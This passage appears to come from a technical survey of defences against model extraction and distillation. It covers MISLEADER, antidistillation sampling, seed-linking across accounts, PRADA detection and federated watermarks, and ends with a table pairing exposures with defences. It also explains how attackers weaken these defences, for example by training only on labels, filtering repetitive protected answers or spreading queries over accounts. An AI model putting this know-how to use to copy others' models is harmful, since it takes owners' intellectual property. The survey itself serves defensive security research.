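The owner of a finished federated model can replace the model it offers for queries. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng and colleagues train a substitute that should agree with the original on ordinary inputs but be difficult to copy. If M is the original, d the substitute and C a simulated attacker's copy, d minimises

E[L(M(x), d(x))] − λ E[L(C(x̃), d(x̃))]

Here x is an ordinary training image, and x̃ is one altered by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring to stand in for an attacker's query. L measures the disagreement between two models, and λ sets how much weight the defence gets. The simulated copy keeps training to match d, while d keeps training to differ from it. Cheng and colleagues train three such substitutes with different architectures and return the average of their probabilities.

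The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 copies in percent.

| Victim and answers used | No defence | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, probabilities | 87.36 | 40.70 |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 84.67 | 71.04 |
| CIFAR-100, probabilities | 58.72 | 15.28 |
| CIFAR-100, labels only | 72.57 | 55.82 |

The first row makes the defence look much stronger than it is, because an attacker who used only the top class rather than the probabilities would get a copy with 71% accuracy instead of 41%. The realistic reduction on CIFAR-10 is therefore about 16 points, from the best attack without the defence to the best attack with it. Older defences that only perturb the probabilities did even less against this label-only attack, and three of them left the CIFAR-10 copy with at least 84% accuracy.

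The defended service was more accurate than the original, scoring 95.46% against 94.91% on CIFAR-10 and 78.15% against 76.71% on CIFAR-100. But it uses three networks, which usually do better than one. The fair baseline for measuring the defence's effect on accuracy would be an ordinary ensemble trained without the second term, which might have scored higher still. The owner also has to train the simulated attackers and run three networks for every query.

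Cheng and colleagues report that *MISLEADER* also beats other defences against Knockoff Nets. They leave the study of attackers who adapt to it to future work. The method is also harder to use in a federation because it needs the training data, which no single party holds.

### Sampling that hinders distillation

A language model has many acceptable ways to answer a question, which gives its owner more freedom than a classifier's owner has. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use this freedom to choose words that teach a student badly. The model picks its next token with a probability proportional to

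exp(log p(token) / τ + λ Δ(token))

where p is the model's own probability, τ the temperature and λ the strength of the defence. The extra term comes from a small proxy for the unknown student, with parameters θ:

Δ(token) = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε

Here g is the gradient of the proxy's loss on a task such as solving maths problems, and ε is a tiny step. Moving θ along g makes the proxy worse at the task. A token that becomes more likely after this move gets a higher score, because learning to produce it tends to push a student in the same harmful direction. The method needs two runs of the proxy for each token.

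On maths problems, the protected model could still answer 70% correctly while students trained on its answers became worse than before training. Raising the temperature harmed students as much only when the model's own accuracy fell to 20%. The harm from the protected model's answers also carried over from a Qwen proxy to a Llama student.

Even so, this protection makes the model give its customers more wrong answers. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report that the model's accuracy dropped by 20%, while the student's dropped by about 40%. They also found that the protected answers often contain repetitive passages, and that removing these before training raised the student's accuracy significantly.

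Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies how many queries the attacker sends, how many different prompts it uses and what the interface allows. Most published tests assume an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the answers as they arrive. *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark of these defences, makes this assumption deliberately, while *The Distillation Game* (2026) argues for testing against students that filter or reweight what they collect. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that its changes to the style of answers survived an older paraphrasing program, but a current language model would be a harder test. Retraining the victim's output layer against a proxy student had limited effect against the attack in *JudgeStealer* (2026), which copies models that grade other models' answers.

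*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* defends against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, without lowering the quality of any answer. The provider sorts queries into groups by meaning and counts how many queries each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the random seed used for the answer. A single customer's answers vary as much as before. But the fifth question about fractions from one account uses the same seed as the fifth from another, so an attacker with many accounts collects near-duplicate answers.

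In a test on school maths problems, a Llama student improved from 43.59% to 73.39% with ordinary answers and to 62.72% with the defence. On a coding test, a Qwen student improved from 56.70% to 71.95% without the defence and to 65.20% with it. Both students still made more than half of their original gains when the defence was used. The defence is also less effective when an attacker's questions cover many subjects, and it does nothing against a single account.

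That last limitation matters most in distributed learning, where a consortium partner may need only one account. A server that receives logits doesn't need a randomly sampled answer, so there is no seed to control. The time-varying transforms that protect the stages of a pooled language model have a similar limitation, because they leave the model's answers unchanged.

### Detection and proof

Services can look for unusual queries. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes one method, PRADA, which raises an alarm when the distribution of an account's queries no longer resembles ordinary use. PRADA cannot detect a semi-honest server in federated distillation, because that server sends no unusual queries. The model's owner might recognise the copy later, but only if they can query or inspect it. If the server uses the copy privately, the owner has nothing to test, so a consortium may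 need contractual rights to audit the server.

Most watermarks for federated models address the different problem of identifying who leaked the shared parameters. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) makes each client's version of the model give secret responses to its own set of special inputs. If a leaked model gives client 3's responses but no other client's, it probably came from client 3. *FedOT* (2026) does something similar for image generators and ties the mark to the model's internal representation, so that replacing the marked component badly damages the images. *FLClear* (2025) reconstructs a visible mark from a suspect model's parameters.

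A copy trained on a model's outputs has new parameters, so a mark stored in the original parameters may not carry over. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested watermarks that rely on secret responses to 50 unusual trigger inputs. The researchers trained copies on the original models' labels for ordinary inputs, using four datasets and several types of model, including ordinary neural networks. The copies were accurate, but all failed the watermark test because they matched the secret responses no more often than chance. The attacker had never queried the triggers, so the copies could not learn the responses to them. The original models were not federated, but the same reasoning applies to a server that trains only on a public dataset.

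A mark in the model's answers has a better chance of surviving copying. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites work by Sander and colleagues in which a statistical pattern in a model's text left detectable traces in student models, even when the marked text was a small part of their training data. For classifiers, Zhao and colleagues describe some marks that the owner trains into the model along with its ordinary task, so that removing them damages the model, and others that are designed to carry over into copies.

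In federated distillation, if client k marks its predictions by putting a faint pattern in its logits, the pattern also enters the shared average, and every honest client learns some of it. Finding the pattern in another participant's model would therefore not prove that anyone had copied client k. Client k would have to show that the pattern was stronger in that model than in models trained only on the average, which again requires an independent control.

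The table matches the main exposures to the most suitable defences.

| Exposure | Defence to consider first | Main cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Server sees each client's predictions | Secure aggregation with a large enough group | Server cannot check individual predictions; the group's knowledge stays visible |
| Broker must see individual predictions | Labels only, plus contractual audit rights | A copy may still work well |
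| Server copies the client part | More layers on the client, or function secret sharing | More work for the client, or training over 100 times slower |
| Client copies the server part | More layers on the server, or L1 regularisation | Weaker protection for clients' data, or lower accuracy |
| Customer copies a classifier | Labels only, query limits and an ensemble | Several networks to run; label attacks still partly succeed |
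| Customer distils a language model | Fewer details in answers and linked seeds across accounts | Less information for users; one account is enough to avoid the linked seeds |
| Participant leaks shared parameters | A separate watermark for each client | Works only after the leak and may not survive distillation |
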